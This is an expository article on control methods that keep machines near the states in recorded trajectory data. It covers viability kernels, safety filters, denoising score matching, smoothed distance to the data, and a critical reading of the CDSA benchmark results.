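# Learning safe regions from trajectory data for control without full density estimation

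## Safe states, familiar states and the data

Methods for learning safe regions from trajectory data, used in control engineering and machine learning, keep an automatically controlled machine out of trouble by keeping it close to situations it has already been through without harm. They use a log of past runs, which contains the machine's sensor readings, the commands it received, and what happened next. When someone wants to put a new controller on the machine, perhaps because it is faster or does a different job, nobody has a complete list of the ways the machine could go wrong, so the methods rely on the log instead.

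### The system and its recordings

A controlled system has a state x, a list of numbers that describes it well enough to predict what it will do next (for a car: position, heading, speed), and an action u, the command that the controller sends (throttle, brake, steering). The dynamics f give the next state from the present state and action:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ)

In continuous time, many authors write dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where f(x) is the drift with no command and g(x) is how strongly each command in u acts in state x. Real systems also have disturbances and sensor noise. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) includes both in its general statement of the problem, and allows f to be partly or entirely unknown.

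A controller, or policy, is a rule that picks an action for each state. Trajectory data are sequences of states and actions recorded during past operation, and the behaviour policy is whatever controller or person produced them. The designer must use this fixed dataset to build a new controller that does its job without causing harm, and cannot experiment on the machine.

### A state with no collision in it can already be lost

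A car is 10 m from a wall and moving towards it at 20 m/s, with brakes that can slow it by at most 8 m/s². The car has not hit anything yet, but no available action can prevent the crash, because its stopping distance is v²/(2a) = 400/16 = 25 m. Even with full braking, it hits the wall a little over half a second later at about 15.5 m/s. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) gives the same example in general form, where a car approaching the wall can still stop only if it is at least v²/(2a) away. At 10 m, this car could stop only from a speed of about 12.6 m/s or less. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) describes this gap between violating nothing now and being able to avoid failure later as the fundamental problem of *safety-critical control*, the field that deals with such systems.

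Three sets of states are easy to confuse here.

The safe set contains the states that violate no safety requirement. For the car, these are all the states in which it is not in the wall. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) calls this the constraint set and reserves "safe set" for a stricter concept, as do many control engineers.

A stricter concept is the control-invariant set, a set of states in which some choice of actions can keep the system forever. The largest such set inside the safe set is called the viability kernel, or maximal safe set. When the car is 10 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s, it is in the safe set but outside the viability kernel. The kernel depends on the machine as much as on the surroundings. With brakes half as strong, the highest recoverable speed at 10 m falls from 12.6 to about 8.9 m/s.

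The states in the data don't necessarily match either the safe states or the familiar ones. A car park may be safe but absent from the log because nobody drove through it during the recordings. A log that includes a crash also includes the lost states just before it.

Once engineers have a control-invariant set, they can build a safety filter, a component that changes a proposed action as little as possible to satisfy a safety constraint. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) opens with a real example. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming collision, rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. That filter takes over completely when it acts. Other filters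 solve a small optimisation problem at every step to find the permitted action closest to the proposed one. When the dynamics have the form f(x) + g(x)u and the limits on the actions are linear, the problem is a quadratic program, which a computer can solve about a thousand times a second, according to *In-Distribution Barrier Functions* (Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues, 2023).

All of this assumes that the invariant set is already known. The classical method for finding it, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, works backwards from the failure states over a grid that covers the state space. Schoellig and colleagues note that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state dimensions. At a hundred grid points per dimension, the example of the car and the wall, which has two dimensions (position and speed), needs 10,000 points. The five-dimensional model of a car on a race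 track that Wang and colleagues use as their running example would need ten billion. A robot that steers by camera images would need far more, and usually nobody has written down its dynamics either.

### What a harmless recording is evidence of

The methods that use trajectory data instead rest on one assumption: *the trajectories were safe, so being near them is evidence of safety.*

Castañeda and colleagues require that the recordings contain no state from which the system is bound to fail, even if it has not failed yet. A log that ends 0.3 seconds before a car hits a wall contains no collision, but it breaks this assumption because the crash is already unavoidable. They also let whoever supplies the demonstrations decide what counts as "safe", so the filter reflects that person's judgement, good or bad.

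Still, there is a decent argument for the assumption. A recorded run shows both that the system visited a state and which actions got it out again. Suppose the run ends with the car parked somewhere it can stay. If the dynamics are deterministic, every state along the way was in the viability kernel, because the same actions from there would lead to the same parking place. Hobbs and colleagues apply this reasoning to simulated trajectories. If a finite trajectory never leaves the permitted states and ends in a set known to be invariant, its starting point is safe for all time. With recordings, the argument does not require knowing f. A run that breaks off while the car is moving shows only that the car was safe for as long as the recording lasted.

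A state near a recorded safe state may not be safe itself. Suppose the log contains the car at 10 m and 12.5 m/s, from where it stopped with about 23 cm to spare. If a new controller reaches 10 m at 13 m/s, it needs 10.6 m to stop. The two states are still neighbours under any measure of closeness that ignores braking. The log is therefore good evidence of safety in the middle of a well-recorded region but poor evidence at its edge, where a controller built to be faster will probably spend much of its time.

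The action matters too. The driver in the log was braking, so the recording contains no evidence about what happens when a controller accelerates in the same state. This is a reason to measure familiarity for state-action pairs rather than states alone.

### Why controllers leave the data

A second reason to stay near the data applies whether or not the recorded runs were safe. It is clearest in offline reinforcement learning, which aims to learn a policy that maximizes a numerical reward from a fixed dataset, without further interaction with the system.

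*Fighting Uncertainty with Gradients* (Suh, Yang and colleagues, 2023) studies a version in which the designer first fits a dynamics model to the recorded transitions by minimising its mean squared prediction error. An optimiser then searches for the action sequence with the highest total reward according to that model.

Fitting the model reduces its error only where there are recorded transitions. Elsewhere the model still predicts a next state, but no data have corrected that prediction. When the model's errors make a plan look worse than it is, the search discards it, but it favors plans that the errors make look better. With enough candidates, model error will tend to raise the winning plan's score. In *Lyapunov Density Models*, Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022) use the term "model exploitation" for the bad commands that result.

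An experiment by Suh and colleagues shows how badly planning with a learned model can fail. The system was a dot moving in a plane, which the planner observed as a 32 × 32 greyscale image, and each action was also a 32 × 32 image. The team trained the model on 200,000 random samples and used an optimiser to plan 15 steps ahead. The plan had a predicted cost of 0.80, but its cost on the true system was 1,862. The optimiser had found images that resembled no real observation but scored a very low cost under the cost formula, a weighted average over pixels.

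That setting is especially prone to this failure because the optimiser can adjust 15,360 numbers, far more than most controllers have. But the same team also saw the failure in a much smaller problem, swinging up a pole hinged to a cart. They drew a million samples from a limited box of states. With nothing to keep it inside the box, the planned trajectory left it, and the real swing-up failed.

Even without an optimiser, a policy that only imitates the recorded actions can reach a state that the demonstrator never visited, and its behaviour there is unpredictable.

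The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for unfamiliarity from the reward:

r(x, u) − β μ(x, u)²

Here μ measures how far the pair (x, u) is from what the data support, and β is its weight. A μ that is everywhere at least as large as the model's true error also bounds the error at whatever plan the optimiser picks, but such a μ is hard to find.

Kang and colleagues aim to keep learned components reliable, which they explicitly distinguish from satisfying physical safety constraints. They also concede that being close to the data does not guarantee an accurate model. Reliability and physical safety are easy to confuse because both aims lead to the same behaviour when the demonstrations are safe. They lead to different behaviour when the data include crashes. A model trained on many crashes may predict them very well, and a controller that stays near those data is then predictable but dangerous.

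### What a density would give, and why it is hard to get

The most complete description of familiarity is a probability density p(x, u), which measures how concentrated the data are around each state-action pair. The support is the set of states, or state-action pairs, that the data distribution can produce. Out-of-distribution means outside the support, or where the data are too sparse to trust a learned model. Kang and colleagues make this usable by choosing a level c and counting a pair as in-distribution when its density is above c.

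A density assigns a number to every state and action, so a designer can set a threshold on it. The density also ranks unfamiliar states against each other, and its gradient gives the direction back towards the data. But it does not by itself keep the system near the data because, as Kang and colleagues point out, an action can clear the threshold now and lead to a state in which every action falls below it. Sparse data plays the same role here as the wall in the braking problem.

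Estimating the density is difficult for two reasons. The first is the normalising constant. A density must integrate to one over the whole space. A neural network can easily output some score E(x) that is low for familiar inputs and high for strange ones (x now stands for the whole input, actions included), but to make a density of it one needs

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, with Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

In two dimensions a computer can calculate Z by summing over a grid, but for a single 32 × 32 image the integral runs over 1,024 dimensions, which is too many for a grid. Some models are designed to avoid the integral. Normalising flows, which Kang and colleagues use, build the density from invertible transformations whose effect on volume can be computed, but this requirement restricts the network's architecture. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which accurate likelihoods (the values of the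 density at given points) were still hard to learn in high dimensions.

The other difficulty is that an estimate can be close to the true function while its slope is far off. Suh and colleagues give the example of a true function f(x), which here can be any function and not the dynamics, and an estimate f(x) + α cos(ωx). The estimate is never wrong by more than α, but its slope can be wrong by as much as αω. With α = 0.01 and ω = 1,000, the estimate is off by at most 0.01, but its slope can be off by 10. An optimiser that climbs such an estimate gets stuck on ripples that have nothing to do with the data.

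A ripple of 0.01 makes almost no difference to a threshold test, but it can ruin a planner that follows the gradient. This constructed example proves that small errors in value don't limit the errors in the gradient, but it doesn't show that trained density models usually ripple this badly.

### A gradient, a distance or a boundary

Most uses in control do not need the whole density, and there are three cheaper things to learn in its place.

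The score function is the gradient of the log-density. Because the normalizing constant Z does not depend on x, its gradient is zero, so ∇ log p(x) = −∇E(x). A network can learn this vector directly from data with noise added. The score gives the direction in which the data become denser, but that direction alone does not determine whether the current state is acceptable.

Another is the distance from a point to the nearest recorded one. It needs no training, but every query requires a pass through the dataset, which has a million points in the cart-and-pole problem. Suh and colleagues tried to train a network to predict a smoothed version of the distance, but could not get it to perform well in reasonable time because computing each training target also required the full dataset. Distance also depends on units. Someone has to decide whether one metre is as far as one metre per second, and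 the car at 13 m/s shows that this choice can determine whether a state is judged safe. The smoothed distance is closely related to the score, since its square is, up to scale and an additive constant, the negative log-density of the data after blurring with noise.

The last is a boundary, a function that is positive on familiar states and negative elsewhere. Only its sign has to be right, so learning it is closer to classification than to density estimation and requires no normalising constant. However, a classifier needs examples from both sides of the boundary, and a log of safe runs has none from the negative side. Castañeda and colleagues generate negative examples by taking recorded states, applying actions that the demonstrators were unlikely to choose, and treating the states one step later as if they were unsafe.

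## Learning the direction in which data become denser

The score, the gradient of the log-density, does not depend on the normalising constant Z:

s(x) = ∇ log p(x)

Here x is a state, or a state and an action combined into one vector. The score's length is the rate at which the log-density increases in the direction the score points.

Suppose the speeds in a car's log follow a bell curve with mean 10 m/s and standard deviation 2 m/s. The score at speed x is −(x − 10)/4. It is −0.75 at 13 m/s and +0.75 at 7 m/s, so its sign gives the direction of more common speeds. Multiplying the whole curve by ten would not change either score.

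### Training on noisy copies of the data

The obvious way to learn the score is to train a network s_θ, with weights θ, to minimise its average squared error on the data:

E ‖s_θ(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²

But the log contains samples from p and no gradients of it, so there is nothing to compare the network's output with. Hyvärinen (2005), in *Estimation of Non-Normalized Statistical Models by Score Matching*, found a way round this. When the square is expanded, only the cross term, −2 ∫ p s_θ · ∇ log p dx, involves both the network and the unknown score. Since p ∇ log p = ∇p, integration by parts turns it into 2 ∫ p tr(∇s_θ) dx, provided that p s_θ vanishes far from the data. Up to a factor of two and a constant, the objective becomes

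E [ tr(∇s_θ(x)) + ½ ‖s_θ(x)‖² ]

which needs only the network and the data. The trace adds up the derivative of each output with respect to its own input, and an exact calculation takes roughly one extra pass through the network per coordinate. For an observation and an action that are both 32 × 32 images, that means 2,048 passes for every training example. Fuge, in *From Continuous Flows to Score Matching*, a textbook chapter, names this cost as the reason the method struggled with high-dimensional data.

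Denoising score matching, which Pascal Vincent proposed in 2011, has no trace. It takes a recorded point x, draws z from a standard normal distribution, and forms a noisy copy

x′ = x + σz

where the noise level σ is the standard deviation of the added noise. Given x, the density q(x′ | x) of the noisy copy is a Gaussian whose logarithm is a constant minus ‖x′ − x‖²/(2σ²). Its gradient with respect to x′ is −(x′ − x)/σ², or −z/σ. That is something the programmer can calculate, so it becomes the training target:

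minimise E ‖s_θ(x′) + (x′ − x)/σ²‖²

This is an ordinary regression. The network receives a noisy point and predicts the noise in it, rescaled and with the sign reversed.

It is not obvious that this yields the score of anything. Many different clean points could have produced the same x′, and each gives a different target. Under squared error, the best possible output is the average of those targets given x′. To find that average, write the density of the noisy data as p_σ(x′) = ∫ p(x) q(x′ | x) dx and differentiate:

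∇p_σ(x′) = ∫ p(x) q(x′ | x) [−(x′ − x)/σ²] dx

Now divide both sides by p_σ(x′). The left side becomes ∇ log p_σ(x′). On the right, Bayes' rule makes p(x) q(x′ | x)/p_σ(x′) the density of the clean point given the noisy one, so the integral is the average target:

∇ log p_σ(x′) = E [ −(x′ − x)/σ² | x′ ]

The best network therefore outputs the exact score of the noisy data, even though training does not require computing that score. Rearranging gives x′ + σ² ∇ log p_σ(x′) = E[x | x′]. Adding σ² times the score to a noisy point moves it to the average of the clean points it could have come from.

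The disagreement between targets persists, so the training loss doesn't approach zero even when training succeeds. Fuge trains a small network on a ring of two-dimensional clusters with σ = 0.1. A network that always output zero would have an average loss of 1/σ² = 100. The loss starts at 99.96 and is still 78.5 after 380 passes through the data, yet by the end of training the learned arrows point towards the clusters. Judging the quality of a learned score therefore requires a measure other than the loss.

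### Why one noise level is not enough

The network has learned the score of blurred data. The score of the unblurred data, which the designer presumably wanted, is a poor target. Song and Ermon (2019) identified two problems with it in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, while developing a way to generate images.

One problem is sparse data. The training objective averages over the data, so a large error in a region with almost no data barely increases it. A controller that has drifted away from the recorded trajectories is in such a region.

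The other problem is that data often lie on a thin surface inside the space of all possible inputs. The density is zero off the surface, so its logarithm has no gradient there. This is common in control. If the behaviour policy was deterministic, each recorded state comes with exactly one action, and the state-action pairs lie on the graph of that policy. Pressing the brake slightly harder in the same state then gives a pair off the surface. In a box-pushing experiment by Suh and colleagues, the state was the position of several motion-capture markers. The markers keep fixed distances from one another, so most combinations of coordinates can't occur.

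Gaussian noise solves both problems in principle. It can move a recorded point anywhere, so the density of the noisy data is positive everywhere, and it is also smooth. But how well a network learns the score of this density depends on the noise level σ. If σ is small, the noisy copies stay close to the data, and the network gets almost no training elsewhere. A large σ spreads the copies over much more of the space but obscures the shape of the data.

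Song and Ermon therefore train one network on a decreasing sequence of noise levels σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_L, with the noise level as an extra input. Suh and colleagues use the same idea with the objective

Σₖ σₖ² E ‖s_θ(x′, σₖ) + (x′ − x)/σₖ²‖²

The factor σₖ² keeps the smallest noise levels from dominating the training. The target is −z/σ, so its average square grows as σ shrinks. In the team's image experiment, which used 232 levels from σ = 50 down to 0.01, the average square is 25 million times as large at the smallest level as at the largest.

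To generate an image, Song and Ermon start from random numbers and use the score for σ₁, which covers the widest area. They take small steps along it, adding a little fresh noise each time, a procedure called Langevin dynamics. They then repeat the procedure with σ₂, starting from the result, and continue down the sequence. Their *Improved Techniques for Training Score-Based Generative Models* (2020) explains that they use this order because Langevin dynamics may fail to converge correctly when it passes through regions without training data, where the estimated score is inaccurate. The fresh noise is there to make the images varied, so a controller meant only to return to familiar states can leave it out and climb the log-density. This is roughly what Suh and colleagues do in their planner, Score-Guided Planning.

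Even a perfectly estimated score lacks some information about the density. Song and Ermon point out that if the data form two clusters that don't overlap, the score inside each cluster doesn't depend on its share of the data. A manoeuvre that makes up 1% of a log can therefore have the same score around it as one that makes up 99%. More noise makes the clusters overlap, so their relative sizes affect the score between them, but a gradient still doesn't give the absolute density.

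### The score as the gradient of a distance

A dataset is a finite list of points x₁, …, x_N, and for such a list the density of the noisy data has an explicit formula. It is the average of N Gaussian bumps, one centred on each point. Suh and colleagues use this to connect the score to the distance from the data. They define the smoothed distance to data by

d_σ(x)² = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) + C

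where C is a constant that keeps the result positive. The sum is a soft version of a minimum. The nearest point contributes the largest term, and as σ shrinks the other terms become negligible, leaving half the squared distance to the nearest point (plus C). Apart from C, the soft minimum is never above the true minimum and never more than σ² log N below it. With a million points and σ = 0.1, that gap is at most 0.14.

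The connection takes two lines to prove. In n dimensions each Gaussian bump carries the factor (2πσ²)^(−n/2), so

p_σ(x) = (1/N) (2πσ²)^(−n/2) Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²))

Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −σ² gives

−σ² log p_σ(x) = −σ² log Σᵢ exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) + σ² log N + (n/2) σ² log(2πσ²)

The first term on the right is the smoothed squared distance without its constant C, and the other terms don't depend on x. (The published proof has log(2πσ) in the last term, an error that doesn't affect the gradient.) Gradient ascent on the log-density of the noisy data is therefore the same as gradient descent on the smoothed squared distance to the data. A network trained by denoising score matching learns the gradient of that distance from small batches, without searching the whole dataset for each training target.

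Distance is also easier to relate to the error of a learned dynamics model. Suppose the model's error changes by at most L per unit of distance. Then its error at x is at most its error at the nearest recorded point plus L times the distance to that point. Suh and colleagues prove a version of this bound for the smoothed distance. Because L is unknown, they suggest estimating it from how steeply the error changes between pairs of recorded points. That seems reasonable while the dynamics stay smooth. But if there is a wall just beyond the recorded points, the estimate will miss the jump in error there, because no pair of recorded points spans it.

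Differentiating the formula for p_σ gives the exact score of the noisy dataset:

∇ log p_σ(x) = (Σᵢ wᵢ xᵢ − x)/σ²

The weights wᵢ are proportional to exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/(2σ²)) and sum to one. At every x, the score points toward a weighted average of the recorded points, in which nearby points count most.

Suh and colleagues use this formula to prove a property they call data stability. They consider a procedure that runs gradient descent on d_σ² until it settles, lowers σ, and runs it again, with σ going to zero. With a random start and suitable step sizes, the procedure converges to a point in the dataset with probability one.

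The proof considers the points where gradient descent can settle. The gradient is zero at such a point x, so x equals the average of the recorded points, weighted by their closeness to x. As σ shrinks, all the weight moves to the nearest recorded point, and x must move there too. The exception is when two recorded points are equally near, because each keeps half the weight and x can sit midway between them. But such a midpoint is a peak or a saddle of the distance, and gradient descent from a random start almost never stops at one.

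This is an advantage over a popular alternative, which trains several dynamics models and treats their disagreement as a measure of unfamiliarity. In a one-dimensional comparison by the same team, the disagreement had local minima away from the data, where descent can get stuck. However, the guarantee requires the exact distance, and Suh and colleagues acknowledge that it no longer holds when a trained network supplies the gradient. Descent also may not end at the recorded point nearest to the start, because its early steps, at large σ, follow an average over many points.

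### Two recorded states with a gap between them

The smallest dataset that shows what the noise level does has two points on a line, at −1 and +1. Imagine that a car has passed a pillar twice, once a metre to the left and once a metre to the right, and that x is its sideways position. The ratio of the two weights at x is exp(2x/σ²), which makes the weighted average equal to tanh(x/σ²). The score is therefore

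s(x) = (tanh(x/σ²) − x)/σ²

The car is now at x = 0.2, slightly to the right of the pillar's centre line and still some way short of the pillar.

| Noise level σ | Score at x = 0.2 | Where climbing from 0.2 ends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | +20.0 | +1.00 |
| 0.5 | +1.86 | +1.00 |
| 0.8 | +0.16 | +0.88 |
| 1 | −0.003 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.038 | 0 |

At σ = 0.5 the score points towards the recorded path on the right. At σ = 1 it is tiny but points the other way, and a controller that follows it will end up at the pillar. The direction changes when σ reaches half the distance between the two recordings, because from then on the two Gaussian bumps merge into a single bump that peaks in the middle. At σ = 1 the blurred density is about 7% higher at the pillar than on either recorded path.

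These are exact scores of the noisy data, so a perfectly trained network would produce the same numbers. They are consistent with data stability, which holds only in the limit as σ goes to zero. If a planner starts at 0.2 with σ = 1 and then lowers σ, its plan first moves slowly towards the pillar and then turns away to the right. This detour is harmless if the car moves only after the planner has finished, but a controller that acts on every intermediate gradient would drive the car along it.

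Using a small σ throughout does not solve the problem either. When σ = 0.1, a car at x = 3 is 20 standard deviations from the nearest recorded point. The exact score there is −200, which correctly points back toward the data, but the network has effectively had no training examples that far out.

### Gradients without a score network

The weighted-average formula can itself serve as an estimate. Repeatedly moving x to its weighted average is a classical procedure called mean shift. The formula needs no training, and new recordings affect the estimate as soon as they are added to the dataset. But like the plain distance, it requires a pass through the whole dataset for every query, and a planner that looks many steps ahead needs a gradient at every step.

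Score networks are closely related to kernel estimates like this one. On a finite dataset, the average in the derivation of denoising score matching is taken over the recorded points, so the network with the lowest possible loss is the kernel formula itself. A real network differs from it because its capacity and training are limited. That can be useful, since the network may fill a gap between recordings with something smoother than a jump from one point to the next. This helps if the gap is a stretch of road that nobody happened to drive on, but the gap could also contain a pillar, and the network can't distinguish the two cases from the recordings.

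A network can also learn a single number at each point, which is then differentiated to give the direction. *Noise-Conditioned Energy-Based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to output an energy E and applies the denoising loss to the gradient of E. This guarantees that the arrows are the gradient of some function, which isn't guaranteed when a network outputs them directly. The energy also gives a value for comparing states, but training takes more computation because it has to differentiate through a gradient.

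The team wanted to use that value as a reward for training a simulated humanoid to reproduce motion-capture recordings, which contain body positions but not the forces that produced them. They trained the energy network on pairs of successive states and flipped its sign so that a higher value meant a more familiar movement. They then used reinforcement learning to search for a policy with a high reward. An untrained policy's movements are far from any recorded motion, so training began with the largest σ. Training switched to a smaller σ when the policy's average return had risen by a set percentage, and switched back if the return fell by the same percentage.

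Diwan and colleagues compared NEAR with Adversarial Motion Priors (AMP), which trains a classifier to tell the policy's movements from the recorded ones while the policy is still learning. They ran each method five times on six motions. With 74 clips of walking, both had an average pose error of 0.51. With a single clip of a shambling "mummy walk", NEAR's error was 0.66 and AMP's was 0.41. AMP also did better on a single-clip spin kick. NEAR matched the smoothness of the recordings more closely in four of the six motions. Diwan and colleagues attribute the single-clip results to the difficulty of capturing a distribution from so little data, which NEAR has to do, whereas AMP only has to classify.

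The evidence for shrinking the noise level is weaker than the two-point example might suggest. With σ fixed at about 9.21, the results for walking and running were practically the same as with a changing σ. On a one-legged crane pose, changing σ lowered the error from 1.38 to 0.94, but the fixed-σ runs varied so much (a standard deviation of 0.8) that five of them are too few to show whether the difference is real. The reward also often dropped suddenly after a switch to a later, smaller noise level, because some of the policy's movements then fell outside the region where the energy was well defined.

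### How much data an accurate score requires

No realistic dataset would be enough for a general density over images of 1,024 pixels. The problem is manageable because recorded data usually vary in far fewer ways. In Suh and colleagues' images of a moving dot, for example, two numbers determine every pixel.

Yakovlev and Puchkin (2025), in *Generalization error bound for denoising score matching under relaxed manifold assumption*, work out what this structure is worth. In their model, a smooth function maps d hidden numbers to a point in D dimensions, and the recording may add some Gaussian noise, so the data lie near a d-dimensional surface without having to lie exactly on it. The smoothness β is, roughly, the number of derivatives the function has. With n independent samples, the squared error of a score network trained by denoising score matching, averaged over the noisy data and added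 up over all noise levels, shrinks at the rate

n^(−2β/(4β + d))

apart from logarithmic factors. If the data lie exactly on the surface, the rate improves to n^(−2β/(2β + d)). The exponents contain d but not D. For β = 1 and d = 2, the general rate means that halving the error takes 8 times as much data, and 4 times as much on an exact surface. With d = 20, the factor in the general case is 4,096. If all 1,024 pixels varied independently, it would be 2 to the power of 514.

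The same paper reports that existing guarantees for kernel estimates do not benefit in this way. One by Wibisono and colleagues contains the factor (log n)^(D/2), which for a million samples is about 190 in four dimensions and 250 billion in twenty. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, so a kernel estimate may be much more accurate in practice, particularly when the state has few dimensions.

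Earlier papers claimed comparable rates for score networks. According to Yakovlev and Puchkin, three of them depend on a faulty step that first appeared in a 2023 proof by Oko, Akiyama and Suzuki. The step takes the difference between two losses and bounds the average of its square by its average times its maximum. This bound holds if the difference is never negative, but the difference between two denoising losses can be negative on individual samples.

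The corrected bounds describe how error scales, but they can't certify that a particular robot is safe. The general bound includes a power of D, and the exponent is 12 in the simplest case. For 1,024 pixels, that is a factor of about 10³⁶. The theory also assumes independent samples, whereas successive states in a trajectory are strongly dependent, so a million recorded time steps may carry only as much information as far fewer independent samples.

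The bounds also get worse as the smallest noise level σ shrinks. For data exactly on a two-dimensional surface with β = 1, halving the smallest σ multiplies the bound by about eight, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Data stability therefore holds in the limit where the theoretical guarantees for a learned score are weakest. A designer has to choose a smallest σ that is small enough to keep the pillar separate from the paths around it, but large enough to learn the score from the available data.

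The error in these results is an average over the places where noisy copies of the data fall. With recordings at −1 and +1 and a largest noise level σ of 0.1, the network's output could point the wrong way at x = 3 and the average would hardly change. The largest σ has to be large enough for noisy copies to reach the states the system might drift into, and the designer has to judge how far that is before seeing the new controller run.

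## Correcting each action with the learned gradient

The least invasive way to use a learned score is to leave an existing policy unchanged and adjust each action just before the machine carries it out. *CDSA* (Conservative Denoising Score-based Algorithm; Liu, Yang and Li, 2024) does this with policies from offline reinforcement learning. The correction is learned only from the recorded states and actions, so an engineer can add it to any policy trained on the same data.

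### Three networks and one sum

CDSA trains three networks. The first, g(x, u), approximates the gradient of log p(x, u) with respect to the action u, and the second, h(x, u), approximates the gradient with respect to the state x. Both learn by denoising score matching, with noise added only to the action for g and only to the state for h. The third is an inverse dynamics model, I(x, x′), which predicts the action that led from state x to the next state x′. Training takes 10,000 gradient steps, compared with a million for the policies that CDSA corrects.

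At run time the policy proposes an action u₀, and the machine executes

u = u₀ + K₁ g(x, u₀) + K₂ I(x, x + h(x, u₀))

where K₁ and K₂ are numbers set by hand.

The action gradient g is the score of the behaviour policy in the current state, because log p(x, u) = log p(x) + log p(u | x) and the first term does not depend on u. If the drivers in a log usually braked in a state where the new policy proposes to coast, g points towards braking.

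The state gradient is the sum of two parts. One is the gradient of log p(x), which points towards states that appear often in the data. The other is the gradient of log p(u | x) with respect to x, which points towards states where the behaviour policy often chose the proposed action. The two parts can point in different directions. If the policy proposes hard braking on an empty road, the second part points towards states where drivers braked hard, which are mostly close to an obstacle.

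### Turning a change of state into an action

A controller can add g directly to its action because both are lists of the same commands. It cannot add h, because h is a direction in state space. In hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a state has 11 numbers and an action has three, the torques at the joints. The controller therefore needs a way to work out which torques would move the robot in the direction of h.

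Liu and colleagues first planned to use a forward model F(x, u), which predicts the next state. The chain rule then gives the direction in which to change the action:

∇ᵤ log p(F(x, u)) = (∂F/∂u)ᵀ ∇ log p(x′), with x′ = F(x, u)

They dropped the idea because nobody can guarantee the forward model's accuracy outside the data, which is where the correction matters most. The formula also depends on the model's slope being right, not only its predictions. The inverse model skips this step by taking the desired next state as an input. They say it gave more stable and effective results. *Recovering from Out-of-sample States via Inverse Dynamics in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) had already used inverse dynamics to train policies that return to familiar states, partly because predicting the next state is difficult in complicated environments.

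The argument is only partly convincing. The inverse model also learned from recorded transitions alone, so unfamiliar states are outside its training data too. Many pairs of states also have no action that leads from one to the other, whereas every state and action has some next state. In the paper's ablation, either correction alone improves on the base policy, and both together do better on almost every dataset. The ablation doesn't compare the inverse model with the forward one.

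There are also three problems with the way the formula uses the inverse model.

CDSA may place the target state much too far away, because it adds the unscaled score, while the step back to the average clean point is σ² times the score. At σ = 0.1, the added step is 100 times as long as it should be. K₂ can't correct this, because it scales the action after the inverse model has received the wrong target. The published settings don't include σ, so the size of the effect in the experiments is unknown.

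The inverse model also returns a whole action, but the formula needs a change to an action. Suppose the state is a car's speed, and holding 10 m/s takes 20% throttle. If 10 m/s is the most common speed in the log, the state gradient there is zero, and the policy outputs 20%. For a transition from 10 m/s to 10 m/s, the inverse model also returns 20%. With K₂ = 0.5, the car receives 30% throttle and accelerates away from the most common speed. (The action gradient would push the throttle back toward 20% if the drivers in the log also used 20%.) Subtracting I(x, x) from the second correction would remove this error.

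CDSA trains the inverse model to minimise squared error, so when several actions lead to similar next states, the model learns their average, which may lead to a different state. To avoid this, *DPDP* (2026), which needs an inverse model to carry out plans, replaces the single prediction with a diffusion model of the whole range of actions.

### The benchmark scores

Liu and colleagues tested CDSA mainly on D4RL, a public collection of datasets recorded in simulation. D4RL scores are scaled so that a random policy gets about 0 and an expert about 100. Nine of the datasets they used come from three robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, which earn points for moving forward. The other six come from AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a target in a maze.

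The correction was applied to policies trained with two methods. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) learns how good the recorded actions were without evaluating unrecorded ones. Policy-guided offline RL (POR) learns to propose a good next state and, separately, to reach it. Each result is an average over five training runs.

| Average score | IQL | IQL with CDSA | POR | POR with CDSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
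| MuJoCo, nine datasets | 57.7 | 61.9 | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| Hopper-random alone | 10.8 | 30.9 | 12.5 | 31.9 |
| MuJoCo without hopper-random | 63.6 | 65.8 | 67.7 | 69.2 |
| AntMaze, six datasets | 56.6 | 68.5 | 79.6 | 83.2 |

More than half of the MuJoCo gain comes from one dataset, hopper-random, a log of a one-legged robot making random movements. It accounts for 20.1 of the 37.6 points IQL gains in total across the nine datasets (53%), and 19.4 of POR's 31.6 (61%). On the other eight datasets, the average gain is 2.2 points for IQL and 1.5 for POR.

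Liu and colleagues suggest that the corrections steady the robot, which earns a reward for every step on which it stays healthy. The scores fit that explanation fairly well. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and the robot gets one point for each step without a fall. On D4RL's scale, scores of 30.9 and 31.9 correspond to about 985 and 1,018 points, roughly what hopper would earn by standing still for the whole episode. The corrected robot has probably learned to stay up without moving forward much. That is better than falling over, but it is little evidence about whether the correction helps a policy that already works.

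The AntMaze gains are spread more widely. With IQL, scores on three datasets rise by 13 to 23 points, well beyond the variation between training runs. On the two medium mazes, the gains are 6.8 and 11.4 points, but the corrected scores have a standard deviation of about 17, so those gains could be luck.

The coefficients raise another doubt. Liu and colleagues set K₁ and K₂ separately for each dataset and each base policy. K₂ ranges from 0.001 to 1 and is largest on hopper-random for both policies. On the other two hopper datasets, both coefficients are 0.001. The inverse model imitates recorded torques between −1 and 1, so the second correction changes a torque by about 0.001 on those two datasets. The first correction may be larger, depending on σ.

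The paper lists the values of the two coefficients but doesn't explain how to choose them. If the team picked the values that scored best in the simulator, the comparison favours CDSA, because setting both to zero gives back the base policy, so even a useless correction would almost never look harmful. None of the 30 corrected scores is lower than the original. An engineer with only a log could not choose coefficients this way, because testing them means running the machine.

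### Which results are about safety

None of these scores measures safety violations. In hopper and the two-legged walker, a fall ends the episode, so safety affects the reward, but so does speed.

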